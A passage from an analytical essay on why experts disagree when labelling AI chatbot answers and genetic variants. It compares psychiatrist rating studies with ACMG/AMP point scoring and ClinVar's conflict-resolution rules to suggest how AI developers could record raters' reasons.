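However, the tags explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Experts agreed on most questions with missing context and disagreed on some complete ones. The 3% figure may still understate the benefit of supplying missing context. If experts had disagreed on the questions with missing context as rarely as on those with no uncertainty, there would have been about 31% fewer disagreements among these 8,526 cases.

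That assumes the missing context caused the extra disagreement, but vague questions may also have criteria that are harder to grade, such as whether the answer asked the patient for the right details. HealthBench's context-seeking group had the highest disagreement rate, at 30%.

*Contextualized Evaluations* (2024) provides more direct, experimental evidence, though from crowd workers rather than experts. The workers compared pairs of AI answers to vague questions, and some of them also saw details about what the user wanted. Agreement was 2.7 to 8.7 percentage points higher among those who saw the details, but only one of the six comparisons was statistically significant. In that comparison, the AI models had also seen the details before writing their answers. Context probably increases agreement a little, but nobody seems to have run the same test with physicians.

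The finding about medical uncertainty is narrower than it sounds, because HealthBench physicians graded whether an answer met a criterion and did not have to settle the underlying medical question. Two physicians may both be unsure whether a treatment works and still agree that the chatbot's answer mentioned this uncertainty.

Medical uncertainty may matter more when physicians have to make the decision themselves. In *AcuityBench*, Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues (2026) had 20 emergency physicians judge how urgently people needed care, with five physicians rating each case. The options ranged from staying at home to going to the emergency department now, and physicians could choose a point between two neighbouring levels. They disagreed enough on 217 of the 667 cases they rated (about a third) that the researchers classed those cases as ambiguous.

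### Same evidence, different answers

The second premise is that experts converge when they share the same evidence. Experts who work from the same documents agree fairly often, but well short of always. In *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026), two doctors checked 129 claims from AI-written conclusions against the same systematic reviews and agreed on 69%.

Some of this disagreement is trivial. *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026) had experts answer questions about the medical records of patients with myeloma, a blood cancer. The experts initially agreed on 65% of 500 items. Adjudicators found that 39% of the disagreements were between interchangeable answers and another 36% made no clinical difference. Only 8% were clinically significant. In a second, smaller set of records, the experts initially agreed on 67% of items, adjudication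 resolved another 22%, and the researchers dropped the remaining 11%. Adjudication therefore settled two thirds of the initial disagreements in that set, close to the share that the genetic laboratories settled.

These were mostly questions about what a document or patient record contains. Agreement also tends to be higher when experts judge whether an answer is correct. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), ten physicians marked answers to clinical questions with an average kappa of 0.61, compared with roughly 0.36 for HealthBench. The comparison is loose because the tasks and the mix of good and bad answers differed.

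### Three psychiatrists

The clearest challenge to the plan comes from a mental health study. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 chatbot responses to invented messages from people with problems such as depression, psychosis and addiction. Four AI models each wrote 90 of the responses. The psychiatrists scored every response from 1 to 5 on eight scales, including correctness, empathy and potential harm.

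Before they started, the experts spent 90 minutes going through the scales, rating practice examples and discussing their differences, but they still agreed poorly. The intraclass correlation (ICC) for a single rater ranged from 0.295 for active listening to 0.087 for "boundaries and ethical disclaimers", where less than a tenth of the variation in scores came from differences between the responses.

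The three psychiatrists disagreed most about responses that might reinforce hallucinations or support suicidal thoughts. Their individual scores for these responses differed from the group's mean by about 0.60 points on average. They disagreed least about responses on attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), where the average difference was 0.46 points. The gap between suicide and ADHD is statistically significant but modest, and the psychiatrists disagreed a good deal on every topic.

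Medical experts can agree more closely than this. In *Large Language Models Versus Physicians in Traditional Chinese Medicine* (2026), five experts rated diagnoses and treatment advice, and their averaged scores had an ICC between 0.75 and 0.94. Averaging makes scores more reliable, so the fair comparison is with the psychiatrists' averaged scores, which had an ICC of only 0.22 to 0.56. When both sets are converted to a single rater to allow for the different panel sizes, the ICC is still higher for the five experts, at about 0.37 to 0.76, than for the psychiatrists, at 0.09 to 0.30. Part of this gap may arise because ICC falls when the items resemble one another, and the psychiatrists gave most responses fairly high marks on most scales.

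Jafari and colleagues then interviewed each psychiatrist for 45 to 60 minutes. Psychiatrist A looked first for anything that could hurt someone and was satisfied with most answers that avoided it. Psychiatrist B cared most about whether a person would go on to seek help, and thought a safe but cold reply could drive them away. Psychiatrist C stressed culture and personal circumstances, which a chatbot usually has no information about. Jafari and colleagues conclude that the ratings differed because the psychiatrists had coherent but incompatible philosophies.

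The interviews make that plausible but don't establish it. Only one person represents each philosophy, so the effect of the philosophy can't be separated from that person's grading habits. All three trained in the United States, and none rated a response twice. They also explained their scores after giving them, and people often misjudge why they made a decision.

C saw the least harm of the three experts, while giving the lowest marks for empathy and boundaries. Jafari and colleagues take C's high scores on the two harm scales to mean that C saw the most danger, in keeping with a strict outlook, but a 5 on those scales means no foreseeable harm. The harm scores therefore support their explanation less well than the paper suggests. Jafari and colleagues call the study an existence proof and ask for replication with other panels.

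### A score that no psychiatrist holds

The boundaries scale covers how clearly a chatbot explains its limits and when it advises professional help. A's scores averaged 3.82, B's 3.54 and C's 2.13. C gave 92% of the responses a 2, including 163 of the 170 that A gave a 4.

Suppose a developer averages A's 4 and C's 2 to get a training label of 3. In the rubric, a 3 means that the chatbot gave a partial disclaimer, such as saying it isn't a doctor, but was still a little too directive. A thought the chatbot had handled its role well, and C thought it had failed to state its role at all, so the 3 describes neither psychiatrist's opinion. Including B's score would change the average, but it still wouldn't match anyone's opinion. A reward model trained on the 3 would favour answers with partial disclaimers, which none of the raters asked for.

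The interviews showed why the experts disagreed. C gave high marks only when the chatbot explicitly reminded users that it was an AI and not a professional, while A was satisfied if the chatbot didn't claim to be offering therapy and suggested professional help.

The rubric left room for this disagreement. A score of 4 requires a clear statement of the chatbot's role and, when warranted, a recommendation of professional care. A score of 2 is for answers that have no disclaimer and also overstep into diagnosis or treatment. An answer that recommends a therapist but never mentions that the chatbot is an AI meets one of the two criteria for each score, so the psychiatrists had to decide for themselves whether to give more weight to the recommendation or the missing disclaimer.

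A developer could split the scale into two questions, whether the chatbot said it was an AI and whether it recommended professional help when the situation called for it. A and C would presumably agree on the first almost every time. They would still disagree about whether a chatbot ought to remind users that it is an AI, but that is a decision about how the product should behave, and the developer could make it openly instead of averaging their ratings.

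### Facts, definitions and values

Jafari and colleagues describe the boundaries dispute as a conflict of values, but it contains at least three sorts of disagreement.

- **Factual:** the experts expect different things to happen. They may disagree about whether a disclaimer makes a distressed person close the chat. Data could settle this, even if nobody has collected them yet.
- **Definitional:** the experts agree about what the answer says but apply a word or rule differently. Whoever owns the rule can settle this by rewriting it.
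- **Value:** the experts agree about the facts and the wording but care more about different outcomes. More data won't show who is right, though someone can still choose a policy.

One way to tell them apart is to ask each expert what would change their mind.

Experts who seem to disagree about facts sometimes disagree about a definition. *NewsBench* (2026), which tests the accuracy of AI news reports, gives the example of a claim that "most states" openly say the UN Security Council has a serious legitimacy deficit. Experts could read the same speeches and still disagree about whether "most states" is accurate, because some might count any government that calls for reform, while others might count only those that use the word "legitimacy".

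Experts may also define a complete answer differently. For *ClinConsensus*, a Chinese medical benchmark, physicians wrote 30 criteria for each case. When other physicians answered 285 of those cases, their answers met about 10 of the 30 criteria on average. Those physicians may have missed important points, or may have thought a good answer could be much shorter.

Raters also disagree because some of them make mistakes. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, studied 350 chatbot conversations that 123 people had each rated for safety. They trained a simple model of each rater's decisions and compared it with a model trained on expert labels. Although the task was to judge the chatbot's reply, some raters had marked conversations as unsafe because of what the user wrote, a mistake that better instructions would fix.

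Other raters objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing a harmful request, a case the instructions didn't cover. Oesterling and colleagues admit that unclear rules and differing values are hard to separate, because clarifying a rule often requires a value choice.

### Is there a fact to converge on?

Jafari and colleagues doubt that adjudication would have helped their psychiatrists. They argue that calibration had already failed, that more discussion might only have made the psychiatrists conform, and that adjudication assumes a correct answer, which may not exist. Psychiatrist B said, "There's no blood test for a good response."

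The point about calibration is weaker than it looks. The psychiatrists discussed practice examples before they began, whereas the genetic laboratories resolved their conflicts by revisiting the variants they disagreed about. Jafari and colleagues didn't have the psychiatrists revisit their disagreements, so the study can't show how many would have remained afterward.

The blood-test argument conflates two claims, that raters can't see the right answer and that there isn't one. Jafari and colleagues say what matters is whether a user seeks help, stays in treatment and improves. Those outcomes are facts, but they become known months after the rater has chosen a score. A trial could randomly assign users to a chatbot that gives explicit disclaimers or one that doesn't, and count how many in each group sought care. Geneticists were in a similar position with rare variants before they had large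 population databases, but there was still a right answer.

Such a trial might not end the argument. Jafari and colleagues point out that strict boundaries may keep some people from relying too heavily on a chatbot but drive away others who have nowhere else to turn. If the trial found both effects, A and C could accept its results and still want different chatbots.

Researchers increasingly treat expert disagreement as information. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) calls it part of the phenomenon under study rather than a data-cleaning problem. That seems right for cases like the boundaries scale, but not every disagreement reflects a difference in philosophy. For *NewsBench*, a fact-checker reviewed more than 200 claims that experts had accepted and an AI judge had rejected. In 60% of them, the AI judge was right or the claim was ambiguous in some identifiable way. One claim was that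 "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired, when some remained.

### A hard case in AI: how urgent is it?

Suppose three physicians read a message from someone with a bad headache. The first two think there is a 1% chance of a dangerous cause. The first says to go to the emergency department now, because missing one such patient in a hundred is unacceptable. The second says to see a doctor tomorrow, because sending a hundred people to find one would swamp the department. These two differ in values. The third physician also says to go now, but only because they put the chance at 10%. The second and third physicians disagree about the facts.

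The dataset would contain two votes for "now" and one for "within 24 to 48 hours", but it wouldn't show that the two raters who chose "now" held different beliefs. If raters also gave their estimate of the risk, the developer could tell whether to look for better medical evidence or to set a policy on how much risk to accept.

Linzmayer and colleagues showed GPT-5.4 physicians' conflicting ratings for their ambiguous cases and asked it to explain the disagreement and choose a label. A physician then reviewed 20 of the most contested cases and thought the model had described the uncertainty well in all 20, but agreed with its label in only 10 and with the panel's middle rating in only 6. Linzmayer and colleagues infer that physicians often see the same clinical question and resolve it differently. However, this is one reviewer's opinion of 20 cases, and it doesn't show whether the physicians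 disagreed about the size of the risk or about how much risk to accept.

### A hard case in genetics: how much risk is "pathogenic"?

To label one of the partly working *BRCA2* variants, geneticists have to decide how much extra risk is enough to call it "pathogenic", as well as estimating how much risk it adds. If a very large study found that one such variant raises a woman's lifetime risk of breast cancer from 12% to 25%, they would still have to decide whether that increase is enough.

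Any disagreement about how to label this variant would be partly about definitions. ACGS's *UK Practice Guidelines for Variant Classification* (2020) focus on highly penetrant variants, meaning those that make most carriers ill, so this one would fit them poorly. But according to slides from the US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI, 2023), inherited diseases have to be defined as a state of increased propensity to develop symptoms. A healthy carrier could then count as having the disease, but the definition doesn't specify how large the increase must be.

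Where to draw that line depends on what follows from the label. A doubled risk might justify giving a woman extra scans but not removing her healthy breasts. *A risk-informed concept of disease* argues that when medicine describes diseases in terms of risk, people set the threshold partly by considerations such as the economic payoff of a diagnosis. Kukla (2022) argues in *What Counts as a Disease, and Why Does It Matter?* that patients, doctors and other groups use the word "disease" for such different purposes that no single definition can serve them all.

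The 90% threshold for "likely pathogenic" is another value choice. It sets how certain a geneticist must be, not how much the variant must raise the risk. A geneticist could be 99% certain that a variant raises the risk only slightly. Harrison and Rehm (2019) report in *Is 'likely pathogenic' really 90% likely?* that the guideline's committee thought 90% was enough to justify action by a physician and high enough to keep later downgrades rare. Harrison and Rehm could check, at least roughly, whether laboratories met that standard, by following what happened to their classifications. No such check could show that the committee should have chosen 80% or 95% instead, because the right threshold depends on how bad it is to act on a harmless variant compared with ignoring a dangerous one.

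Geneticists therefore face value questions too, such as how much certainty is enough, but a committee settled that one publicly before they looked at any particular variant. Two laboratories that disagree about a variant can usually debate the evidence without reopening that question. Where nobody has set the threshold, as with low-penetrance variants, geneticists have much the same trouble as the psychiatrists. Each psychiatrist had to decide alone, while scoring, how much a chatbot should disclose about itself, and the dataset recorded only a number from 1 to 5.

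## Scoring the evidence behind a label

Jafari and colleagues had to interview their psychiatrists to find out what lay behind the scores. Geneticists' reasons are often easier to find, because anyone who follows the 2015 guideline notes which criteria a variant met. A colleague who doubts the classification can check the list. Laner (2026) gives an example in *The ACMG/AMP Recommendations for Variant Classification*, a set of slides from a talk, where the list was enough to reveal a mistake. A variant had the label "likely pathogenic", although its listed criteria, two for and one against, amounted to very little evidence.

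But a list of criteria doesn't show how close a variant came to getting a different label, so geneticists have been turning the criteria into numbers.

### From criteria to probabilities

*Modeling the ACMG/AMP Variant Classification Guidelines as a Bayesian Classification Framework* (Tavtigian, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2018) tested whether a probability model could reproduce the 2015 guideline's rules for combining evidence. The guideline committee had written those rules without using probability theory.

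The model starts from a prior of 0.10, the probability that a variant is pathogenic before anyone looks at the evidence. One reason for this value is that a laboratory testing a panel of relevant genes might find around ten variants in a patient, and perhaps one of them is the cause. The guideline also implies a prior of at least 0.10, because a variant that meets no criteria is classified as a variant of uncertain significance (VUS), and that category starts at a 10% probability of pathogenicity.

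Each piece of evidence then multiplies the odds that the variant is pathogenic. Very strong evidence multiplies them by 350, which means geneticists would be 350 times as likely to see it if the variant were pathogenic as if it were harmless. The multiplier for each weaker grade is the square root of the multiplier for the next stronger grade.

| Grade of evidence | Multiplies the odds by | Points |
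|---|---|---|
| Very strong | 350 | 8 |
| Strong | 18.7 | 4 |
| Moderate | 4.33 | 2 |
| Supporting | 2.08 | 1 |

Benign evidence divides the odds instead, by 18.7 if it is strong and by 2.08 if it is supporting. The probability after all the evidence, called the posterior, is

posterior = (odds × prior) / ((odds − 1) × prior + 1)

where "odds" is the product of all the multipliers. Multiplying them assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent, which isn't always true.

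The square roots come from the guideline's structure. Many of its rules let two criteria of one grade replace one criterion of the next grade up. Using two criteria of the same grade squares their multiplier, so each grade's multiplier has to be the square of the one below. The figure of 350 has weaker support. Tavtigian and colleagues searched for values that fitted the rules. They could use 350 with any prior from 0.10 to 0.32, and with a prior of 0.25, even 81 would work.

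The points in the table came two years later, in *Fitting a naturally scaled point system to the ACMG/AMP variant classification guidelines* (2020). They let a geneticist add instead of multiply. Each point multiplies the odds by about 2.08, so the combined odds are 350^(points/8). Six points give odds of about 81, and the posterior is (81 × 0.10) / (80 × 0.10 + 1) = 0.90. The labels below use the thresholds that Laner gives for the forthcoming standards.

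| Points | Combined odds | Posterior | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.053 | 0.006 | Benign |
| −1 | 0.48 | 0.05 | Likely benign |
| 0 | 1 | 0.10 | VUS |
| 3 | 9.0 | 0.50 | VUS |
| 5 | 38.9 | 0.81 | VUS |
| 6 | 81 | 0.90 | Likely pathogenic |
| 10 | 1,514 | 0.99 | Pathogenic |

Of the guideline's 18 combining rules, 16 fit the model. The other two give the stronger label to the weaker evidence. Two strong criteria are enough for "pathogenic" under the guideline, but they total 8 points, which gives a posterior of 0.975, short of the 0.99 that the model requires. One very strong and one moderate criterion total 10 points, which gives a posterior of 0.994, but under the guideline that variant is only "likely pathogenic". Tavtigian and colleagues worry more about the first case, because overstating the evidence is more likely to cause serious harm.

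Scoring also helps when the evidence conflicts. The 2015 guideline doesn't explain how serious a contradiction between criteria has to be before a variant becomes a VUS. With points, a geneticist can subtract the benign evidence from the pathogenic evidence. Two strong pathogenic criteria and one strong benign one leave 4 points, or a posterior probability of 0.675, which is a VUS. A variant with 12 points of pathogenic evidence and one supporting benign criterion has 11 points and stays pathogenic.

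Switching to points changes few labels. *Assessing Allele Frequency Information* rescored 6,606 variants that expert panels had classified, and 299 (4.5%) changed category. Of these, 71 went from pathogenic or likely pathogenic to uncertain, and five went from uncertain to likely pathogenic.

### Two laboratories, one point apart

The *LDLR* variant of the woman with high cholesterol meets two moderate criteria and one supporting one. This gives it 5 points and a posterior of 0.81, so Laboratory A calls it a VUS.

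Suppose Laboratory B has the same evidence but accepts one more supporting criterion, which applies when a patient's symptoms or family history are highly specific to a disease with a single genetic cause. Laboratory A rejected this criterion because faults in other genes, such as *APOB*, can also raise cholesterol. Laboratory B gets 6 points and a posterior of 0.90, and reports "likely pathogenic".

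ClinVar would list this as a medically significant conflict. Suppose Laboratory C has barely examined the variant and finds that it meets no criteria. Its posterior is 0.10, and it also reports a VUS. In the public record, A and C agree and B is the outlier, even though A's estimate is 9 percentage points from B's and 71 from C's.

A and B have a threshold conflict, in which two similar estimates fall on opposite sides of a cutoff. Doctors still need the cutoff to decide whether to act. But if laboratories published their points along with their labels, anyone resolving conflicts could see that A and B disagree about one weak criterion, and could prioritize variants on which the laboratories are ten points apart.

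The posteriors are less exact than they look because they depend on the assumed prior. If the prior were 0.20 instead of 0.10, Laboratory A's 5 points would give a posterior of 0.91, enough for "likely pathogenic" without the disputed criterion. The 2020 paper that introduced the points lists this as a weakness, since the scale restricts users to a narrow range of priors and obscures its dependence on a prior.

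Laboratories can also agree on the score and disagree on the label, because several versions of the thresholds are in use. *Genetic determinants of testicular sperm extraction outcomes*, a study of male infertility, counts −1 point as likely benign, while *Precision screening facilitates clinical classification of BRCA2-PALB2 binding variants* counts it as uncertain. Both studies require −7 points for "benign". The forthcoming standards require only −4, because they allow a benign variant up to a 1% chance of causing disease, whereas the original model allowed at most 0.1%. A laboratory that has stored its scores can apply the new threshold to old variants without rereading any evidence.

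### The draft standards and their pilot

ACMG and AMP are working with ClinGen and the College of American Pathologists on SVC (sequence variant classification) v4.0, the successor to the 2015 guideline. According to ACMG (2025), it keeps the five labels and adds points, along with decision trees that guide geneticists through each type of evidence. It will also divide the VUS category into low, mid and high. ELLA's *Adapt to ACMG Sequence Variant Classification (SVC) 4.0*, a summary of an early draft, puts these at 0 to 1, 2 to 3, and 4 to 5 points.

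In that early draft, a variant's absence from population databases no longer earns any points. Without those two points, the *LDLR* variant would have a score of 3 and a posterior of 0.50 if everything else stayed the same.

The standards are late. ELLA's developers expected them in 2024. The third phase of the pilot, planned for March 2026, did not start until 14 July, according to ClinGen's *All v4 Pilot Calculator UI News* (2026). The pilot's ClinGen calculator carries a warning that the standards are a draft and that nobody should use it for clinical work. No final version seems to have come out since, so the thresholds could still change.

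In the phase of the pilot that Biesecker and colleagues reported in March 2026, more than 40 curators from 25 institutions classified 20 variants, with an average of 22 classifications per variant. The organisers gave everyone the same evidence, including clinical data and estimates of how common each disease is. This removed one of the main reasons laboratories disagree.

All the curators agreed on 14 of the 20 variants on the three-category scale, but on only eight on the seven-category scale, which split VUS into three. Adding categories creates more boundaries that can separate similar estimates. For example, all 17 classifications of one of the variants with the lowest agreement were VUS, but the curators were divided between "high" and "mid".

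These results look better than those from 2016, when nine laboratories fully agreed on only 34% of variants on the five-category scale, but the comparison is a poor test of points. The earlier laboratories had to find much of their own evidence, and the new pilot had no comparison group using the 2015 rules. Full agreement is also a strict standard with 22 classifications, because one differing classification is enough to prevent it.

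The most useful part of the pilot may be a question the organisers added at the end, asking each curator whether they agreed with the classification the rules had produced. In one case all the curators had reached "likely benign", but 8 of 19 (42%) thought the evidence, which was only about how common the variant is, didn't justify it. A normal agreement study would have recorded this case as full agreement.

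Biesecker and colleagues later extended the pilot to 30 variants, and the same problem came up again.

| Expected result | Curators' classifications | Share who doubted the result |
|---|---|---|
| VUS-high, 5 points | 27 VUS-high, 2 likely pathogenic | 3.4% |
| Likely pathogenic, 7 points | 16 likely pathogenic, 9 VUS-high, 1 VUS-mid | 11.5% |
| Likely benign, −1 point (population data only) | 24 likely benign, 2 VUS-low | 42.3% |
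| Likely benign, −1 point (computer predictions only) | 26 likely benign | 42.3% |

The first row shows a real threshold conflict, like the one between Laboratories A and B. In the last row, agreement is perfect, but 11 of the 26 curators doubted the result. For four of the 30 variants, more than 20% of curators doubted the result, and three of those four were classified as likely benign based on a single point.

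This may be because the prior of 0.10 sits exactly on the border between "uncertain" and "likely benign". A single point of benign evidence lowers the probability to 5% and makes the variant "likely benign", whereas the 2015 guideline required at least two supporting benign criteria. The curators may have objected to the new threshold, or they may not have believed that a variant with no evidence starts at 10%. The pilot's yes-or-no question can't separate these explanations, but it showed the organisers where to look, and they say they have been changing the draft in response.

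### A record that someone else can check

ClinGen's *ACMGv4 Variant Pathogenicity Profile*, a draft data format, shows how a laboratory could store all this. Each record contains the classification, the total score, the people or organisations responsible, and the dates. It also contains a tree of evidence, with a score for every branch and the rule that produced that score.

The example variant causes hearing loss and scored 16 points. Observations of affected patients earned 5.5 points, which the rules cap at 5 for that branch. Of the 5.5, 3 were awarded because a child had the variant and neither parent did. Another 4 points came from evidence that the patients' disease fits this gene specifically, and 7 from laboratory data on what the variant does. If a second laboratory gave the variant 9 points, a program could compare the two trees and find the branch where they differ.

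The designers haven't decided whether to store the score that the rules produce separately from the curator's edited version. There is a good case for keeping both, because the edits show where experts thought the rules had gone wrong, and nobody could find those edits without the original score.

Recorded reasons can also improve tests of AI. *CGBENCH* (Queen, Zhang and Zou, 2025) is a benchmark built from ClinGen's records. In one task, a language model reads a scientific paper and an expert panel's rules, then chooses the criterion that the paper's evidence meets and the strength of that evidence. In another, it decides whether a given criterion is met. Queen and colleagues also compared the models' explanations with those the human curators had written. The eight models, all from 2025 or earlier, often misread a paper's results even when they classified the evidence correctly, and scoring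 only the classifications would have missed these errors.

### What raters of AI answers could record

AI developers could similarly ask each rater to give a verdict and note which considerations mattered and how much. This is an extrapolation from genetics, and the numbers below are invented.

Two of three physicians preferred Answer A for the man with back pain. Suppose the physicians had recorded their reasons and scored each one, using positive numbers for A and negative numbers for B.

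| Consideration | Physician 1 | Physician 2 | Physician 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lists the warning signs | +3 | +3 | +3 |
| A answers the question he asked | +1 | +2 | +1 |
| B asks about his history first | −2 | −1 | −5 |
| Total | +2 | +4 | −1 |

All three physicians noticed the same things, but Physician 3 gives much more weight to asking questions before giving advice. More medical evidence on how often such questions catch a dangerous case might change that weighting. Otherwise, the developer has to decide how the chatbot should behave.

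Suppose instead that Physician 3 had given 0 for the warning signs, +1 for answering the question and −2 for asking about his history. The total is still −1 and the vote is still for B, so the votes alone are identical in the two cases. But here the physician seems to have overlooked the list of warning signs, and a second look might resolve the disagreement.

The pilot's extra question would also be worth copying. If a rater's points favour A but the rater prefers B, the form has probably left out something the rater cares about. Developers should keep the preference for B rather than change it to match the total.

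### How this differs from a rubric

With a rubric like HealthBench's, developers can already see which criterion two graders disagreed about, which they couldn't see from a single overall score. But graders can't change the points or add a consideration that the rubric missed. Physician 3, for example, couldn't use such a form to say that asking questions first deserved five points instead of two.

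Geneticists start with default weights for each kind of evidence and may adjust them. Similarly, people labeling data for AI could use a short list of standard considerations with default weights, which they could change if they gave a reason. If raters chose their weights freely, they would be hard to compare, because one person's 5 might be another's 3.

A variant's points measure the evidence for a single claim, that the variant causes a particular disease, whereas a rubric's points usually measure how good an answer is, which depends on several things. Because *WHBench* adds these points together, five formatting failures can lower an answer's score as much as one safety failure, though perhaps nobody intended them to be equivalent.

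### Where the weights come from

Experts chose the weights in genetics, so scoring doesn't remove expert judgment. Tavtigian and colleagues showed that the guideline's rules are mostly consistent with one another, but not that they are right. A committee that overrated every kind of evidence by the same factor could have written equally consistent rules. The model also gives all strong criteria the same weight, which Tavtigian and colleagues admit may be wrong.

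Geneticists can test the weights on variants already known to be pathogenic or harmless. Suppose 40% of the pathogenic variants and 10% of the harmless ones meet a "strong" criterion. Meeting it then multiplies the odds that a variant is pathogenic by 4, so the criterion should get about 2 points instead of the usual 4. The test works only if nobody used that criterion to classify those variants.

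AI developers could run the same kind of test on considerations that rest on a prediction. If physicians give points to answers that list warning signs because they expect patients to seek help sooner, a trial could check whether patients seek help sooner. No such test exists for Physician 3's −5 if it reflects a belief that a doctor owes every patient a few questions before giving advice.

Geneticists can add points for family data to points for laboratory data because both change the probability of the same claim. Safety and warmth have no such common unit, which is a serious problem for any total score. When Psychiatrist A puts safety first and Psychiatrist B puts warmth first, their totals would combine a judgment about the answer with a judgment about what matters. Even in genetics, not everyone wants a single scale. *Stepwise ABC system variant classification of any type of genetic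 variant*, from a working group of the European Society of Human Genetics, presents a two-dimensional alternative.

Developers could still record each rater's weights without adding them up, report safety and warmth separately, and use the weights to tell whether raters disagreed about the answer or about priorities. But to train a reward model that produces one score, someone has to decide how much safety counts relative to warmth. It would be better to decide this openly than to let it depend on which raters were working that day.

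Recording reasons also takes time. Even at the low end of the typical recipe for a reward model, comparing every pair of answers takes 900,000 judgments. One extra minute for each would add 15,000 hours of work, which would be very expensive if physicians did it.

Developers could save time by choosing a random sample in advance and collecting reasons only for that sample, before any rater sees another's vote. With a 5% sample, the extra minute would add 750 hours. Asking for reasons only when raters disagree would also save time, but raters who know that a colleague has challenged their verdict may look for reasons to defend it.

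## How ClinVar ranks, overrules and sets aside submissions

ClinVar calculates the aggregate classification from the submitted labels and the review status of each submission, which it displays as stars. A laboratory that scores its evidence can also submit the point total, but the total doesn't affect the aggregate classification.

| Stars | Source of the classification |
|---|---|
| Four | A practice guideline |
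| Three | An expert panel with ClinGen's approval |
| One | A submitter that publishes its criteria and gives either its evidence or a public contact |
| None | A submitter that doesn't |

Only an aggregate classification can have two stars, which means that several one-star submissions agree.

One star is easy to earn. Under ClinGen's *Guidelines for Applying for Review Status in ClinVar* (2015), a laboratory must confirm that it reviewed the evidence thoroughly and post a document defining its categories. ClinVar does not check whether the criteria are good, so the star mainly means that a reader has criteria to check or someone to ask.

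The calculation goes like this:

1. Find the highest review status among the submissions on the variant.
2. If a practice guideline or an expert panel has classified the variant, use that classification and stop.
3. Otherwise, if any submissions have one star, leave out those with none.
4. Sort the remaining labels into three groups: pathogenic, uncertain and benign. If they all fall into one group, report them together, for example as "Benign/Likely benign".
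5. If they fall into more than one group, report a conflict and list how many submitters chose each label.

Suppose nine laboratories with one star each submit "benign" and a tenth submits "uncertain significance". ClinVar then reports a conflict and lowers the variant from two stars to one, the same rating as a variant that only one laboratory has classified.

If three laboratories submit "pathogenic" and an expert panel submits "likely benign", the aggregate is "likely benign" with three stars. The laboratories' submissions stay on the page with their labels unchanged, but a doctor who reads only the aggregate will not learn that anyone disagreed.

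In a third case, one laboratory with published criteria submits "uncertain significance" and five without them submit "pathogenic". ClinVar reports the aggregate as "uncertain significance", with one star and no conflict. One of the five may have excellent evidence but not have provided its criteria.

ClinVar doesn't decide which submitter is right unless the variant has a classification from an expert panel or practice guideline. This keeps a lone laboratory from being outvoted when it has seen something the others missed, but it also lets one careless submission cast doubt on a classification that nine laboratories share.

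ClinVar uses a different rule where it expects submitters to differ. Laboratories grade variants that arise in tumours by how useful they are for diagnosis, prognosis or treatment, and the grade can depend on the type of cancer. ClinVar reports the highest grade from the submissions with the best review status and doesn't calculate conflicts. AI developers could also choose a separate rule for each kind of label, for example by treating a disagreement over a fact as a conflict but only recording a disagreement over tone.

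### What counts as a conflict

ClinVar has changed its definition of a conflict twice. Until May 2018, any difference between the five standard labels, even "pathogenic" against "likely pathogenic", counted as a conflict on records covering one variant and one condition. Since then, only differences between the three groups have counted. In June 2022, ClinVar added five newer terms to those groups, for variants that raise risk modestly or make only some carriers ill.

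Conflicts disappeared from those records in May 2018 without any laboratory having to change its classification. Lazareva and colleagues started their six-year count in April 2018 because of the new definition.

The 2022 change affects the variants that geneticists find hardest to label. One laboratory may call a variant "pathogenic" while another calls it an "established risk allele", because they disagree about how much risk it carries. ClinVar puts both terms in the pathogenic group, so it displays them side by side and reports no conflict. It keeps every original label, so users can still count these cases as disagreements.

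### Setting aside records that nobody updates

Old mistakes can persist for years under these rules. *ClinVar and HGMD genomic variant classification accuracy has improved over time* found that a variant's classification usually changed because other laboratories submitted different ones, and very rarely because the first submitter changed its own entry. The researchers examined ten variants that had once counted as pathogenic and later received other classifications. By 2020, eight of them had conflicting classifications. The paper calls such variants "zombies" when the conflict persists because of an outdated claim rather than a real dispute.

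ClinVar can ask a laboratory to correct an old record, but updating is voluntary and some submitters can't do it. So in 2023 the archive began setting some records aside. NCBI's *ClinVar partners with ClinGen* (2023) presented this as a way to handle problem records that don't need an expert panel.

Trained ClinGen curators review the records, starting with cases where a laboratory contradicts itself or a conflict is medically significant. Anyone can nominate a record for review. A curator who thinks a submission is wrong chooses one of 11 set reasons, such as an outlying claim without enough evidence, and can add a comment. If the case needs expert judgment, the curator leaves the record alone.

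ClinVar then emails the reason to the submitter, who has 60 days to update the record or dispute the reason. If the submitter does nothing, ClinVar flags the record, which remains visible but no longer counts towards the aggregate. The flag applies only to that version of the record, so a later update removes it, though curators can review the new version. ClinVar also flags some duplicates automatically.

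If the tenth laboratory in the first case had classified the variant in 2014 without giving evidence, flagging its submission would return the aggregate classification to "benign" with two stars. If the laboratory resubmitted a year later with new family data and still classified the variant as "uncertain", the conflict would return.

In the project's first year, according to *ClinGen Curation of ClinVar*, curators reviewed more than 11,000 records and ClinVar flagged 4,020 of them, from 320 submitters. The flagged records concerned 3,285 variants, and flagging resolved 82% of those in conflict. Of the flagged records, 84% were outliers, out of date or short of evidence, and usually at least two of these. Another 13% claimed that a variant was pathogenic in a gene with too little evidence linking it to the disease. A few concerned the wrong disease. For example, one submission called a variant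 in *GJB2* benign for a dominant form of hearing loss, although the variant causes a recessive form.

"Resolved" here means that the aggregate no longer shows a conflict, though the laboratories may still disagree. The project has also resolved less than a tenth of the 28,000 serious conflicts in the archive. Even if all 3,285 variants had been serious conflicts, 82% of them would be only about 2,700. But flagging is quick. In a pilot with three expert panels, curators could deal with about half of the conflicting variants in a few minutes each, compared with many hours of panel time.

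Submitters questioned 22 of the 4,020 flagged records, and ClinVar withdrew six of those flags, so more than a quarter of the questioned flags were wrong or at least not worth defending. The error rate across all flags should be well below a quarter, because submitters with a good case were presumably the most likely to complain. It could still be well above six in 4,020, because submitters had updated only 29% of the flagged records and some submitters may never have read the email. An independent review of a random sample of flags would give a better estimate.

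### How an expert panel earns its three stars

ClinGen expects a panel to be international and to include doctors, laboratory geneticists and researchers from several institutions. The panel in *Adaptation of ACMG/AMP Guidelines for Clinical Classification of BMPR2 Variants* has 16 members from nine institutions and deals with a gene linked to high blood pressure in the lungs.

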